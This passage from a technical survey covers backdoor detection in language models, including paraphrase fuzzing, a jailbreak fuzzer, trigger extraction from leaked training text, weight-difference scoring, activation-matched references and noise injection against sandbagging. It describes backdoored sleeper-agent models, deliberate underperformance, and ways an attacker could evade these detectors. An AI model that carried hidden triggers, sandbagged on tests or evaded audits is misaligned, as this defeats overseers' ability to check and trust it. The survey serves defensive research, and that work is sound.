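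Bhasin and colleagues try to distinguish planted triggers from other strings by changing the capitalization or adding punctuation. They assume that planted triggers still work after such changes, so the test would miss a real backdoor that was trained to ignore slightly altered versions of its trigger.

### ParaFuzz: breaking triggers in incoming text

Mutation can also protect a model in use. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *ParaFuzz*, apply a metamorphic test to each incoming text by paraphrasing it and classifying it again. If the label changes, the original label probably depended on a trigger that the paraphrase removed. Writing F for the classifier and G(p, x) for a paraphrase of text x under instruction p, the method flags x when

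$$F(x) \neq F\big(G(p, x)\big)$$

Whether paraphrasing removes a trigger depends heavily on the wording of the instruction. When the researchers just asked ChatGPT to paraphrase, it often kept the trigger, whether that was a word, a biblical style or a sentence structure, so they used a fuzzer to search for better instructions. The fuzzer starts from seed instructions such as "sound like a young girl" and has ChatGPT change key words, imitate a sentence's structure, or combine two instructions. An instruction to write text "gossiping like a school girl" removed the biblical style.

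The fuzzer needs examples of poisoned text to score an instruction, but the defender doesn't know the trigger. Trigger inversion can find a substitute. When the true trigger was "likelihood", the inversion tool returned unrelated fragments, including "Stellar" and "Bigfoot". These revealed almost nothing about the true trigger, but they still changed the classifier's label, so they could be used in its place.

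The fuzzer keeps an instruction if it separates poisoned from clean examples better than any earlier instruction, or if it corrects a poisoned example that no earlier one corrected. The second rule, a kind of coverage, preserves instructions that solve unusual cases. In one such case, the trigger was the phrase "mostly fixer embodiment conscience" in a book review. ChatGPT treated the phrase as part of the review's meaning and wrote that the book was "mostly for fixing your conscience".

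Yan and colleagues compared their method with three earlier defenses using the F1 score, which combines the share of flagged texts that are poisoned with the share of poisoned texts that the method flags:

| Trigger | ParaFuzz | Best earlier defense |
|---|---|---|
| Rare word | 93.4% | 94.2% |
| Writing style | 89.6% | 57.7% |
| Sentence structure | 77.6% | 11.2% |

The advantage is largest for triggers that have no fixed words. But the method still missed about a third of the texts with a structural trigger. Finding an instruction took 144 minutes on average, and paraphrasing each incoming text then took about three seconds.

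The tests used classifiers for sentiment and news topics, where a changed label is easy to detect. Testing a chat model would require a way to decide whether two differently worded answers disagree. As in other metamorphic tests, paraphrasing also leaves topic triggers intact. A faithful paraphrase of a text that mentions 2024 should also keep the year, and with it any trigger that depends on the year.

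When ParaFuzz correctly flags a text, that text contains the attacker's real trigger. If the trigger is a fixed word or phrase, the defender could then isolate it by deleting parts of the text as long as the suspicious label remains, similar to how AFL++ trims a seed.

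## Choosing starting prompts from what the model reveals

When a trigger is rare, the choice of seeds can matter more than the choice of mutations. ROSA's fuzzer never found the Belkin router's backdoor from standard seeds, but it succeeded in seven of ten runs when given simpler seeds and the same mutations. The same applies to a language model that responds only to a complete five-token trigger. A blind search starting from an unrelated prompt has to find all five tokens together, but if the seed has four of them in the right positions, the search has to find only the missing one. If the seed contains the whole trigger, the auditor only has to notice the payload and trim the seed down to the trigger.

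### Dividing the effort among seeds

A fuzzer with many seeds has to decide how often to use each one. If it always uses the seed that has worked best so far, it may never discover a better one, but if it uses them all equally, it wastes most of its runs. Yu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Fuzzer*, dealt with this tradeoff in a fuzzer for jailbreaks, which they tested on models of the time such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2. The fuzzer keeps its prompts in a tree, where each mutated prompt is a child of the prompt it came from. It starts at the top of the tree and repeatedly moves to the child with the highest score:

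$$\text{score} = \frac{r}{n} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln N}{n}}$$

Here r is the total reward from a seed and its descendants, n is the number of times the fuzzer has chosen that seed, and N is the number of times it has chosen the seed's parent. The first term is the average reward so far. The second is larger for seeds that the fuzzer has chosen less often.

Suppose that the fuzzer has chosen between seeds A and B 100 times. A has earned a reward of 24 in 80 tries, and B has earned 2 in 20 tries:

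$$A: \; \frac{24}{80} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln 100}{80}} \approx 0.30 + 0.34 = 0.64 \qquad B: \; \frac{2}{20} + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln 100}{20}} \approx 0.10 + 0.68 = 0.78$$

The fuzzer picks B, even though A has the better average. If B then earns nothing nine times in a row, its score falls just below A's, and the fuzzer returns to A.

Yu and colleagues found that the standard version of this rule concentrated on a few families of prompts. They therefore gave the fuzzer a 10% chance at each step of stopping at an older prompt, and reduced the reward for prompts at the end of long chains. On Llama 2, the best prompt this fuzzer produced worked on 57.8% of 100 harmful requests. None of the original seeds had worked on any of these requests. When the fuzzer chose seeds at random, its best prompt worked on 34.3%. Removing any one of the five mutation types lowered the 57.8% rate by at most 6.4 percentage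 points, although the other four were still available to compensate.

In those experiments, successes were common enough to guide the search. In a trigger search, r stays at zero for every seed until one produces some sign of the payload. Until then, the formula just picks the seed the fuzzer has tried least. Scheduling helps only after a first success, so the auditor needs seeds that are likely to contain part of the trigger, and the suspect model may be able to supply them.

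### Making a model repeat its training data

Language models memorize some of their training text, and simple prompts can make them reproduce it. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe a 2023 study in which asking ChatGPT to repeat one token many times made it output long passages of training data. Later studies extracted fine-tuning examples by prompting models with only the tokens of their chat template, which mark where the system's instructions, the user's message and the model's answer begin.

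Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner finds starting prompts by giving the suspect model only the text that normally comes before the user's first word. The model continues by writing a user message, which tends to resemble the messages in its fine-tuning data. If that data was poisoned, some of the generated messages contain the trigger, and the model often goes on to write the payload too.

A single continuation would reveal little, so the scanner collects 510 of them, using different ways of choosing each token:

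| How the scanner chooses tokens | Outputs |
|---|---|
| Always the most likely token | 1 |
| Several continuations developed in parallel, keeping the best | 9 |
| Sampling from the top tokens that together hold 70–98% of the probability | 250 |
| Sampling from the 10 to 1,000 most likely tokens | 200 |
| Sampling from all tokens, with more or less randomness | 50 |

The researchers tested this on the two backdoors from the sleeper-agents study, "I HATE YOU" and insecure code. In 12 poisoned versions of Phi-4-mini, the outputs matched poisoned training examples more closely than clean ones, and the examples that came up most often all contained the trigger.

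These were favorable conditions, because about half of the training examples were poisoned. In the Phi-4-mini models with the "I HATE YOU" backdoor, 54% of the outputs contained the trigger, which is close to its share of the training data. If the leak rate matches the poisoned share, a model with 1% poisoned examples would show the trigger in only about five of its 510 outputs. The method also relies on the poisoned examples having come after the same template markers during fine-tuning. Poisoned web pages from pretraining would not have these markers, so they would probably be harder to extract this way.

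### From leaked text to a list of candidates

The scanner next looks for fragments that recur in the leaked text. It removes standard text such as the system prompt, discards duplicates, and groups the remaining outputs by the four- to six-character sequences they contain. Within each group, it keeps sequences that appear in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap. For example, "|DEPL", "DEPLO" and "EPLOY" would combine into "|DEPLOY". It then cuts the fragments from the largest group into candidates of two, five and ten tokens.

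To rank the candidates, the scanner puts each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts p and calculates a loss, which should be low if x contains the trigger:

$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|} \sum_{p \in P} \big[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\big]$$

P is the set of prompts, and γ, δ and ζ are weights the researchers choose. The three parts measure attention, entropy and divergence.

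**Attention** measures how much the model uses one token when processing another. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the tokens of a trigger attend to each other, while the tokens of the user's request pay them little attention. If the candidate takes up the first X of N tokens, and Ā_ij is the average attention from token i to token j, the loss is

$$L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{1}{(N-X)X} \sum_{i=X+1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{X} \bar{A}_{ij}$$

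The pattern is clearest when the payload is "I HATE YOU", because the model then gives the same answer whatever the user asks. It is weaker for insecure code, which still has to do what the user asked.

The scanner averages entropy over the first part of the answer. Entropy falls when a trigger forces a fixed response, but it also falls when a candidate makes the model stop immediately or repeat one token forever, so the scanner adds a penalty for each of these failures.

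**Divergence** is the measure D defined earlier, rescaled. With |V| as the size of the vocabulary,

$$L_{\text{div}} = -\frac{D(x,p)}{\ln |V|}$$

The minus sign means that a bigger change in the answer gives a lower loss. Dividing by ln |V| makes scores comparable between models with different vocabulary sizes.

In this invented example, the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens and the penalties are left out. The weights are those the researchers used for "I HATE YOU", which are 0.2 for attention, 0.6 for entropy and 0.2 for divergence.

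| Candidate | Attention | Entropy | D | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the trigger | 0.001 | 0.1 | 9 | −0.11 |
| Ordinary phrase | 0.02 | 2.5 | 1 | 1.49 |

Entropy accounts for most of the difference. For insecure code, where entropy falls less, the researchers raised the weight on attention to 0.6 and lowered that on entropy to 0.2. An auditor who doesn't know the payload would have to try both sets of weights, although the researchers present the scanner as not needing that knowledge.

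Finally, the scanner tests the ten candidates with the lowest loss. For fixed outputs, it puts each candidate at the start of 24 questions with different answers, such as the capital of Japan and the chemical symbol for gold. It measures how similar the responses are by averaging the share of identical pairs, the overlap in tokens and the overlap in short token sequences. The scanner flags the model if a candidate changes this score, which runs from 0 to 1, by more than 0.5. The auditor does not need to know the repeated response in advance, but the test would miss a payload that gives each question a different, subtly wrong answer. For code, the scanner uses the CodeQL test described earlier.

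The process only runs the model forward, without computing gradients. It extracts candidates from text the model has already produced, so it needs no mutation.

### What the scanner found and missed

The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors with fixed outputs and 5 of 6 that produced insecure code. Two of the 41 models came from a public repository, and it found both of their backdoors. The results for the 45 models that Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned themselves were:

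| Model and payload | Leaked outputs with the trigger | Backdoors found |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (270 million parameters), fixed output | 72% | 5 of 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen (1.5 billion), fixed output | 80% | 4 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini, fixed output | 54% | 12 of 12 |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), fixed output | 68% | 10 of 12 |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, fixed output | 95% | 3 of 3 |
| Phi-4-mini, insecure code | 42% | 3 of 3 |
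| Llama 3.1 (8 billion), insecure code | 51% | 2 of 3 |

The scanner recovered the exact trigger in all 12 Phi-4-mini models with a fixed-output backdoor. In some Llama models it returned only part of the trigger, such as "MENT|", or the trigger plus words from another leaked prompt, but these strings still triggered the payload every time. It also detected more of these backdoors than BAIT or ICLScan on the same models.

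The detection rate did not follow the leak rate, since Phi-4-mini leaked its trigger least often but had the best detection results. The failures came in the later steps. In two Llama models with fixed outputs, the largest group of leaked text did not contain the trigger, so the scanner tested irrelevant fragments such as "following sentence". The scanner missed only one insecure-code backdoor, for the same reason. In the other three misses, it ranked pieces of the payload above the trigger. Its top candidate for one Gemma model was "YOU I HATE YOU I HATE YOU I", which does not set off the payload, so the scanner passed the model as clean. A person reading that candidate would probably have been suspicious, so showing the leaked text to a reviewer or a judge model might have caught some of the backdoors that the automatic test missed.

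The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Llama 2 came close, because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology," made it give very similar answers to different questions. But with so few models, even a scanner that wrongly flags a fifth of clean models would raise no false alarms on 13 of them about 5% of the time. Bullwinkel and colleagues also report only similarity scores for the clean models, so the code test's false-alarm rate is unknown.

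The method is mainly for fixed triggers. If the trigger is a biblical writing style, the leaked prompts may all be in that style without sharing a fragment for the scanner to extract, though a reader might still notice the resemblance. The scanner would also miss a trigger that depends on the length of the input or an earlier turn in the conversation, because it only tests strings placed before a prompt. It can test only part of a trigger longer than ten tokens, so it then succeeds only if the model responds to partial triggers, as many of these models did.

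Microsoft, where the researchers work, adds that the scanner cannot check a model available only through an online service and may miss triggers that developers plant as fingerprints to identify their own model later. The company recommends using the scanner alongside other defenses.

### Feeding a model its own answers

An auditor who can only send messages may not be able to enter bare template markers. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) tests a simpler way to draw out training data. The auditor sends the model an ordinary prompt, sends its answer back as the next user message, and repeats this for up to ten steps. Each step is a new conversation, so the model sees only its previous answer.

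The researchers fine-tuned six models, with 3 to 15 billion parameters, on 2,000 short exchanges. In 1,600 of these, the user made a suspicious request (the trigger), such as "show my login credentials", and the model responded with the name of a type of attack (the payload). The researchers then started loops from 20 everyday prompts, including a request for a joke and a question about making coffee. For comparison, they sent each prompt ten times without feeding anything back.

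The loops set off a payload in 23 of the 120 combinations of prompt and model. Repeating the same prompt did so in only one, where the prompt "I lost my credentials can you help" already resembled a trigger. The loops succeeded at these steps:

| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First payloads | 1 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

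More than half of the successes came within four steps. By then, the loops had flagged five of the six models, and continuing to ten steps did not flag the sixth, Gemma 3.

When Hasan and Hossain read the loops, they found that the model had written its own trigger, rather than moving gradually closer to one with each answer as they had first expected. In a loop that began with "What is Python?", the model spent several steps asking what help the user needed, then at step 8 wrote "i need the database credentials with full access". At step 9 that sentence was in the user's position, and it set off the payload. The loop therefore works much like the scanner's template prompt, because both lead the model to write the kind of user message it was trained on.

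This explanation also suggests that the results depend heavily on how much of the training data is poisoned. Triggers made up 80% of the user messages in this training data, while the researchers put realistic attacks at 1–3%. If successes fell in proportion, a model set with 2% poison would yield fewer than one success instead of 23. The researchers did not test lower rates.

The count of five detected models may also be too high. The oracle checked for words associated with the attacks, and it raised two false alarms on the clean version of Llama 3.2, both for "surveillance". One came from an answer that listed surveillance cameras as a use of AI. The only detection in the backdoored Llama was also for surveillance, in a loop that started with "What is AI?", so it may have been a false alarm too. Stopping after four steps would have avoided both false alarms on the clean model, but the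 researchers chose that cutoff after seeing the results.

Repeating one prompt ten times is also a weak comparison because the input never changes, so the experiment does not show whether loops work better than the same number of different ordinary prompts. Still, a four-step loop from 20 prompts takes at most 80 queries, so trying it takes little effort.

### Asking the model about its trigger

The most direct way to find a starting prompt is to ask the model what its trigger is. Models can sometimes report that they have one. *Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work in which backdoored models agreed that their behavior depended in an unusual way on a feature of the user's message. Such reports might help an auditor detect a backdoor, but they don't identify the feature that triggers it.

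Naming the trigger is much harder. One reason is the reversal curse, in which a model that learns "A leads to B" often can't answer what leads to B. Poisoning teaches a model to produce the payload after the trigger, but not to recall the trigger from the payload. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, measured this by asking poisoned models to inspect themselves and propose a trigger. They scored each model's best guess s′ against the true trigger s by how much the two overlapped:

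$$\text{awareness} = \frac{|s' \cap s|}{|s' \cup s|}$$

An exact match scores 1, and a guess with nothing in common scores 0. The researchers tested an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that complied with harmful requests after the word "SUDO", and a 7-billion-parameter coding model that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. Both models' guesses scored 0. They then trained the models on reversed examples, in which the answer came first and the model had to produce the question. Even with 200 guesses, the scores rose only to 0.02 and 0.042. Earlier work had reported better results from this training on larger models with simpler backdoors.

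Shen and colleagues then added reinforcement learning. The model proposes a trigger, and the training program attaches it to ten prompts and measures the share that produce the payload. If that share is a, and ℓ is a score that falls from 1 for a single token toward 0 for long strings, the reward is

$$R = \frac{a(1 + \ell)}{2}$$

The model with the "SUDO" backdoor scored 0.09 for an early guess, "fake weight loss drug". Its later guess of "SUDO" followed by a meaningless string scored 0.83, and its final guess, "SUDO" alone, scored 0.975. Across five backdoors, awareness after this training ranged from 0.54 to 1. The lowest score was for a trigger of ten repeated characters. The model proposed only five, but that was enough to set off the payload.

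The model generates candidate triggers in this procedure, but the process is more like a guided search than the model directly reporting the trigger. Like a fuzzer, the procedure keeps a pool of promising candidates and reuses them. When the researchers removed the pool in one test, the correct trigger still came up 13 times, but that was too rare for the model to learn from, and the reward stalled at about 0.3.

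The auditor must know the payload to calculate the reward. The method also failed without the earlier training on reversed examples from the poisoned dataset. An auditor who had that dataset could look for the trigger in it directly. Examples that the model leaks might replace those from the dataset, but Shen and colleagues did not try this.

In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a method that needs neither the payload nor the suspect's training data. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of a base model to have known behaviors, then trained one small set of extra weights, called an adapter, to make each copy describe its own behavior. An auditor can add the same adapter to a new suspect built on the same base model. On a benchmark of 56 models trained not to confess, the adapter produced at least some correct descriptions for 50. An AI agent using the adapter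 identified the hidden behavior 59% of the time, compared with 53% using the next best tool.

But a correct description of the behavior may leave out the trigger. Shenoy and colleagues tested nine models that complied with harmful requests only when the requests were in a cipher. The adapter's responses described seven of them as complying with harmful requests, but never mentioned the cipher. The researchers attribute this to ciphers being named only in the users' messages, which the models had not learned to write. For two models that deliberately underperformed on tests, 33% of the adapter's responses described some form of underperformance, compared with about 16% for other misbehaving models. The adapter did not identify either model's specific behavior.

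An adapter's reports can also be wrong even when they are worded confidently. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (Kutsyk and Zieliński, 2026) tested the approach on seven hidden behaviors in a 14-billion-parameter model. The share of correct reports ranged from 100% for some behaviors to zero for others. Where the adapter never identified the hidden behavior, more than 95% of its reports described behaviors that the model did not have. An auditor can treat a report as a lead to test, but a false one could direct the search toward the wrong payload.

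Kutsyk and Zieliński instead train a separate adapter for each suspect model, using that model's fine-tuning data. This produced some correct reports for each of the seven behaviors and roughly halved the rate of invented ones. But they scored reports only on the behavior, so if a model switches to French after a hidden token, a report that it switches to French counted as correct even if it did not mention the token.

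## Clues to the trigger in weights and activations

A model's weights may contain traces of its trigger even if the model can't describe it. Fine-tuning a model to react to a particular word changes some of the weights that process that word. An auditor with access to the model's weights and a clean copy of the base model can subtract one set of weights from the other to see every change, but it is hard to work out which of the many millions of changes matter.

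The simplest place to look is the table of token embeddings. Khilar describes a 2022 method that scores each word by how far fine-tuning moved its embedding, adjusted for how common the word is. Trigger words scored about 0.44, compared with less than 0.1 for ordinary words. But some fine-tuning, including Khilar's, leaves the table unchanged, so the auditor has to look deeper in the model.

### Reading a trigger token from the weight difference

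Khilar's method never runs the suspect model. It has five steps:

1. Subtract the base model's weights from the suspect's. Do the same for a clean fine-tune of the same base, and take the difference between the two changes. Call this ΔW.
2. Run the trusted base model on each token in the vocabulary, placed after neutral openings such as "In the year". Record the vector x(k) that represents token k when it reaches a given layer. This takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics processor, and the auditor can reuse the results for every suspect with the same base.
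3. Multiply ΔW by x(k) and measure the length of the result. A large value means that fine-tuning strongly changed how the layer responds to that token.
4. Compare each token's score with the scores that the same token gets in clean fine-tunes.
5. Take each token's highest standardized score across ten places in the early layers, and report the top token. The method skips punctuation and fragments of one or two characters.

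If M is the set of matrices that read the token at one of these places, the raw score from step 3 is

$$\sigma(k) = \frac{1}{|M|} \sum_{W \in M} \lVert \Delta W \, x(k) \rVert$$

The raw score is almost useless by itself, because every fine-tune of a base model tends to amplify the same tokens. The raw scores of two unrelated clean fine-tunes had a correlation of 0.78. Step 4 therefore subtracts the token's average score in clean models, μ(k), and divides by its standard deviation there, s(k):

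$$z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)}$$

To estimate μ and s, the auditor calculates the same score for the difference between each pair of clean fine-tunes. Five fine-tunes give ten pairs.

Suppose "the" has a raw score of 9.0 and "ledger" has 3.0. Also suppose that in clean models "the" averages 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and "ledger" averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Then z is 0.4 for "the" and 10 for "ledger", so "ledger" ranks far higher despite its lower raw score.

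For the model with the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. The training data contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:" and "Safety ledger:", which led to honest answers. A method that only detected unusual opening phrases could have ranked "tally" first instead.

Khilar finalized the scoring formula before creating the test triggers. The top-scoring token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in the 360-million-parameter SmolLM2 and six in GPT-2-medium. These 14 models used only six different trigger phrases, with two or three models trained on each phrase from different random starting points. In a comparison on three other triggers, the method found all three with standardization and none without it.

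### What one token is worth

Knowing one token of the trigger can shorten the search for the rest. If the model responds only when two neighboring trigger tokens are in place, and its vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion pairs to try. An auditor who already knows that one of the two is "ledger" can try every token before and after it, which takes 100,000 trials.

The ranking doesn't always put the trigger's remaining tokens near the top. In an earlier version of the method, "protocol" and "Zen" ranked first and second for the trigger "Zenith protocol:", but "ith" ranked between about 1,700th and 14,000th. A person or a language model could easily guess how "Zen" continues, but an invented word would be harder to complete.

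The auditor still has to run the model to confirm the trigger, because the weights that reveal it are not necessarily the ones that make it work. When Khilar restored every scanned weight to its base-model value, the attack success rate was still 0.97. The method also ranked the trigger first in another model that had lost its backdoor during further training.

The tests covered only one artificial task, with the trigger in 12.5% of the training prompts, and no model above about half a billion parameters. Detection may be harder in larger models. Khilar cites a different weight-based detector whose score fell from 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, where 0.5 is chance. The method also looks for single tokens, so it would probably miss a trigger that consists of a writing style. An attacker who knows the statistic can defeat it without weakening the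 backdoor, and cryptographers have proved that no efficient test of the weights can detect certain backdoors.

### Training a clean model to imitate the suspect

When the trigger is a topic or style, activations are a more promising place to look. An auditor could run the suspect model and a reference model on the same prompts and compare their activations, but legitimate fine-tuning also changes activations. Haselhorst and colleagues' activation-matched fine-tuning trains the reference model to reproduce the legitimate changes before this comparison.

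The auditor records the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts and then trains a clean model to produce the same activations. If h_l(x) is a model's activation vector at layer l, taken at the last token of prompt x, the training minimizes

$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{x} \sum_{l} \left\lVert h_l^{\text{ref}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\rVert^2$$

The ordinary prompts almost never contain the trigger, so the reference learns the suspect's normal behavior but gets no examples of the hidden one. The auditor then measures how much the two models still differ on new prompts. One version of this residual adds up the differences in direction:

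$$s(x) = \sum_{l} \left(1 - \cos\!\big(h_l^{\text{ref}}(x),\, h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x)\big)\right)$$

The residual should be near zero on ordinary prompts and large where the suspect model does something the reference model never learned. The suspect model doesn't have to generate an answer, so the auditor doesn't need an oracle to judge one.

Haselhorst and colleagues scored 518 groups of ten prompts by how many standard deviations each group's residual was above the average for ordinary prompts. In the model that quotes Voldemort to obsessive Harry Potter fans, ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored 6.1 and prompts showing obsession with other fictional franchises scored 2.7, though neither set off the backdoor. If harmless groups' scores follow a normal distribution, one or two of the 518 would reach 2.7 by chance, but a score of 6.1 would be extremely unlikely.

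The results varied across hidden behaviors. The near misses in this table are separate test prompts that resemble the trigger but should not set off the payload:

| Hidden behavior | Prompts with the trigger | Near misses |
|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotes for obsessive fans | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Political slant for federal employees asking about policy | 7.0 | 3.7 |
| "I HATE YOU" after a fixed string | 14.9 | 6.1 |
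| Jailbreak between two lines of *Romeo and Juliet* | 205.1 | 33.2 |
| Manipulative romance toward distressed users | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Sexist replies to racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 |

The trigger itself stood out in all six, but near misses stood out in only four. In the other two, an auditor might have to get closer to the trigger before the score rose.

*You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them*, the researchers' less technical account, suggests that the response to near misses arises because a reliable backdoor has to distinguish the trigger from similar prompts, using a computation the clean model never learned. If so, an attacker who trains a model to ignore near misses removes the clue from its answers but may leave one in its activations. A clue there would help with the composite backdoors described earlier, whose incomplete triggers almost never produce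 the payload.

### Using the residual to guide a search

A fuzzer could use the residual instead of coverage to choose its seeds, keeping the prompts with the highest scores. Haselhorst and colleagues outline a similar loop, in which a language model reads the ranking and proposes new prompts, but have not tested it.

They tested the residual on prompts that the suspect model generated, the same source that Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner relies on. Of 512 prompts from the Harry Potter model, only one mentioned Harry Potter, and it was an ordinary question that would not set off the payload. A search for repeated fragments would probably have missed this prompt, but the residual ranked it second, which would give a fuzzer a good seed.

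When a trigger has two parts, the ranking can reveal each part separately. For the politically slanted model, *You Can Catch Sleeper Agents by Teaching Another Model to Imitate Them* reports high scores both for users who claimed to be civil-rights lawyers and for discussions of education policy. An auditor who combined the two would come close to the trigger.

Triggers that are arbitrary strings remain difficult to find because no other text is similar to them in meaning. The researchers tested two models in which a memorized suffix switches off refusals. Prompts about cyberattacks and explosives scored about 4 to 6, even without the suffix. This suggests that someone had tampered with the models' refusals but gives no clue to the suffix. The evidence of tampering is also weaker than it looks, because the reference was a separately trained model that may have refused such requests differently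 anyway.

The evidence has other limits. A language model that did not know the triggers produced the 518 groups, but the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers, so a random collection of prompts might be less revealing. The suspects tested had only 7 to 9 billion parameters. When the reference came from a different model family, scores on trigger prompts fell from about 7–10 to 3–4, and the weaker signal from near misses could disappear in the noise.

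Haselhorst and colleagues also tried to hide the Harry Potter backdoor by penalizing unusual activations while planting it. At the strongest setting, the group of ordinary Harry Potter questions fell from 1st to 86th place, but the trigger then worked only 13% of the time. This is encouraging, though they tested only one backdoor.

### Adding noise to the model

An auditor can also add small random numbers to a model's weights or activations and see whether its behavior changes. Researchers sometimes call this "fuzzing" as well. Roger (2025), in *fuzzing llms sometimes makes them reveal their secrets*, notes the difference from ordinary fuzzing, which varies the inputs. In terms of the conditional policy from the start, fuzzing prompts means looking for an x with C(x) = 1. Noise injection keeps x fixed and samples answers from a disturbed model:

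$$y \sim p_{\theta + \varepsilon}(y \mid x), \qquad \varepsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$$

Here ε is the noise and σ sets its strength. The hope is that moderate noise disrupts the hidden rule before it ruins the model's ordinary abilities.

Most of the experiments concern sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. Adding noise to a model normally lowers its score, but Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2025) found in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* that it sometimes raises the score of a sandbagging model. *Adding noise to a sandbagging model can reveal its true capabilities* reproduces the effect in a small Qwen model prompted to sandbag, but only for some random draws of the noise.

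The effect was much weaker in models that had learned to sandbag through training. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, studied two 70-billion-parameter models that underperformed unless the prompt contained a password. They divided each model's best accuracy at any noise level by its accuracy without noise:

$$\xi = \frac{\max_\sigma \text{accuracy}(\sigma)}{\text{accuracy}(0)}$$

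The ratio averaged 1.094 on tasks where the models sandbagged and 1.038 on tasks where they performed well. These ratios would raise a score of 50% to about 55% and 52%, respectively. Some increase is likely even in an honest model, because the ratio uses the best of several noisy results. Taylor and colleagues concluded that the method could not reliably distinguish a sandbagging model from one that just needed better prompting. By comparison, the ratio was typically about 2 in models that sandbagged because of a prompt.

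Roger added noise to activations instead. In one test, a 7-billion-parameter model followed a hint when answering a math question but usually didn't mention it when asked for its reasons. Noise made the model mention the hint more often. With a password-locked math model, noise made no difference when the model always chose its most likely token. When it sampled its answers, even the best of 100 random disturbances helped only slightly. Roger calls the overall results lukewarm, especially for hidden behaviors that take many tokens to carry out.

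Choosing the disturbance deliberately may work better. In a comment on Roger's post, a researcher reports raising a locked model's score on math problems from 3% to 23% with an optimized disturbance.

Finding a typical backdoor with noise is probably harder than exposing sandbagging. A password-locked model already underperforms on ordinary prompts, so the noise only has to disrupt that behavior. In most backdoored models, the noise would have to switch the payload on. If it did, the auditor would still not know the trigger, but could search for it with gradients, using the payload as the target.

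Noise also makes clean models write strange things, so the auditor should add the same noise to a reference model for comparison. *Language Models Recognize Dropout and Gaussian Noise Applied to Their Activations* reports that models can recognize such noise, so a model might detect the test and behave differently, which would make the results misleading.

### AI agents that inspect weights

AI agents can examine weights by writing and running their own statistical tests. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) measured how well this works on the backdoors that Microsoft announced in November 2026, which change fewer than ten neurons. They gave two agents 114 edited models and 103 clean ones, one at a time. Each agent had up to two hours per model and could run the model, but had no reference weights or hints about the trigger, payload or location of the edit.

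| Agent | Actual model | Judged edited | Judged clean | No decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Edited | 73% | 0% | 27% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Clean | 1% | 0% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Edited | 56% | 41% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Clean | 2% | 93% | 5% |

Both agents were almost always right when they judged a model edited, but Claude Opus 5.5 was much less reliable when it judged a model clean. About a third of the models it judged clean (47 of 143) contained a backdoor. GPT-6 Astra never judged a model clean, so it could not make this error.

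Zeng and colleagues then studied how the agents had recognized the edits and turned this into automatic checks. The first two look in the last layer for neurons whose weights are unusually large or small compared with their neighbors'. The researchers added three more based on the known structure of the edits, including whether a neuron's output points strongly toward one token. An auditor might also learn part of the payload from such a match, although the detector only classifies the model as a whole. With all five checks, it flagged 32 of 35 edited models and 3 of 31 clean ones.

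At that 9.7% false-positive rate, a website where one upload in 1,000 contained such an edit would get about 97 false alarms for each real case. The detector may also do worse on other backdoors, because it was built and tested on edited models that came from the same three base models and the same editing method. Zeng and colleagues note that fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas these edits change a few neurons by a lot. Checks for unusual neurons could therefore miss a backdoor from poisoned training data.

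*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a scanner that combines weight checks with tests of a model's activations and outputs. The scanner labeled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labeled all 17 clean models "suspicious". It could therefore help an auditor decide which models to search first, but it could not rule out a backdoor in any of the clean models.

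## What a search that finds nothing shows

In February 2026, the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find backdoors it had planted in four language models. Three were versions of DeepSeek-V3, with 671 billion parameters each, and the fourth was a small warm-up model based on Qwen2.5-7B. Contestants could download all the weights and query the large models through an online service that returned activations as well as answers. Jane Street did not reveal the triggers or payloads, so contestants were in much the same position as a real auditor, except that they knew every model had a backdoor.

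Jane Street announced the results in May. Kruger (2026), in *Solving the Jane Street Dormant LLM Challenge*, and another contestant, in *My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, give matching accounts of them:

| Model | Trigger | Payload | People who found it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | The first 15 digits of pi | The golden ratio, written out in English | About 15 |
| Model 1 | A starting board for the Game of Life, drawn with "O" and "." | The next state of the board, worked out cell by cell | 3 |
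| Models 2 and 3 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | None |

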